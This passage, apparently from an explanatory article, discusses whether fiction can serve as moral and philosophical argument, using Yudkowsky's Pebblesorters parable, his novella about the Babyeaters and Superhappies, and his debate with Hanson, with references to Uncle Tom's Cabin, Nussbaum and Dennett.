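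He also describes the related mistake of treating an imagined result as evidence. The Pebblesorters make this mistake when they reassure themselves with what Biko's machine would have done, since Biko never built it. Readers make it if they cite the Pebblesorters as a species whose trust in intelligence ended in disaster, because the parable stops before anyone has built an AI.

Fiction can still introduce a possibility that readers hadn't considered. The computer engineer Wei Dai calls this "fictional insight", according to the LessWrong post *Learning from counterfactuals*. A reader who has always pictured advanced aliens as kind may realise, on reading about the Babyeaters, that this was an assumption. They can start to question it without knowing how common such aliens are.

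### Does literary detail help?

Yudkowsky wrote *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* partly to answer Hanson, who distrusted moral argument in fictional form. Yudkowsky's main example is Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852). He says the novel was a valid as well as a powerful argument against slavery, because readers who feel what it is like to lose a child to a slave trader are using the sympathy that their moral judgement depends on. Some people might never have turned against slavery without the novel.

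He also thinks abstract argument is easier to abuse. Anyone can write the sentence "Slavery is good for the slave", but a believable story in which it is true is much harder to write. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum had defended novels on related grounds in *Love's Knowledge* (1990). She complained that philosophers who use schematic examples tell readers in advance what to notice, while readers of a good novel have to work it out.

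Yudkowsky pointed out that he had published explicit arguments before the novella, but Hanson replied that this was no reason for readers to lower their guard when reading the story. He thought academic philosophy offered "low-sneak" ways to argue about values. Numbering the premises of an argument, for example, makes it easy to find a false one.

Each of them is right about a different kind of judgement. If a judgement depends on what an experience is like, detail supplies something a list of premises can't. Yudkowsky concedes that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* would have deceived its readers if the people it described had felt nothing, so the sympathy a story evokes is only as reliable as the facts behind it. In the novella, he stipulates that the children are conscious.

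Detail does more harm when a judgement depends on numbers. Yudkowsky gives an example from a debate about whether torturing one person would be worse than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. Stuart Armstrong posted a short story about the torture victim, and Yudkowsky thought the proper reply was an equally short story for every speck. He tried to post the words "DUST SPECK" about a thousand times, until the mailing list's software stopped him. The True Ending has the same problem. Readers spend the last minutes with a handful of likeable people on the ship, but no story could give even one page to each of the 15 billion people on Huygens.

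Yudkowsky admits that fiction can bypass readers' critical faculties even when nobody is abusing it. He had doubts about publishing longer stories about the future but not about using fiction for shorter philosophical points, so by that standard the Pebblesorters parable is safer than the novella about the Babyeaters and the Superhappies.

### Why an implausible parable can still work

When readers complained that the Pebblesorters ought to know about prime numbers, someone replied that a thought experiment doesn't have to be plausible, and that nobody criticises the trolley problem for being unlikely. The same person added that the parable would have failed if readers had completely believed in the Pebblesorters, because they would have been paying attention to the story instead of the point.

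Dennett might be less forgiving of the Pebblesorters, who are a long way from any real animal. His rule of thumb is that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and he dismisses questions such as whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it matched one atom for atom. But this matters only if the conclusion depends on the unrealistic part. Every reader is a real counterexample to the Pebblesorters' belief that all intelligent minds want correct heaps, so this part of the parable doesn't rely on fictional evidence.

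The rule's simplicity, which misleads elsewhere, is useful here. Readers can check that 91 is 7 × 13, so they know that Biko made a real mistake. They also know that they have no wish to scatter his heaps. If Yudkowsky had used Smith numbers, most readers would have been unsure whether anyone was ever right about a heap, and they could easily have missed what was wrong with trusting a clever machine to care.
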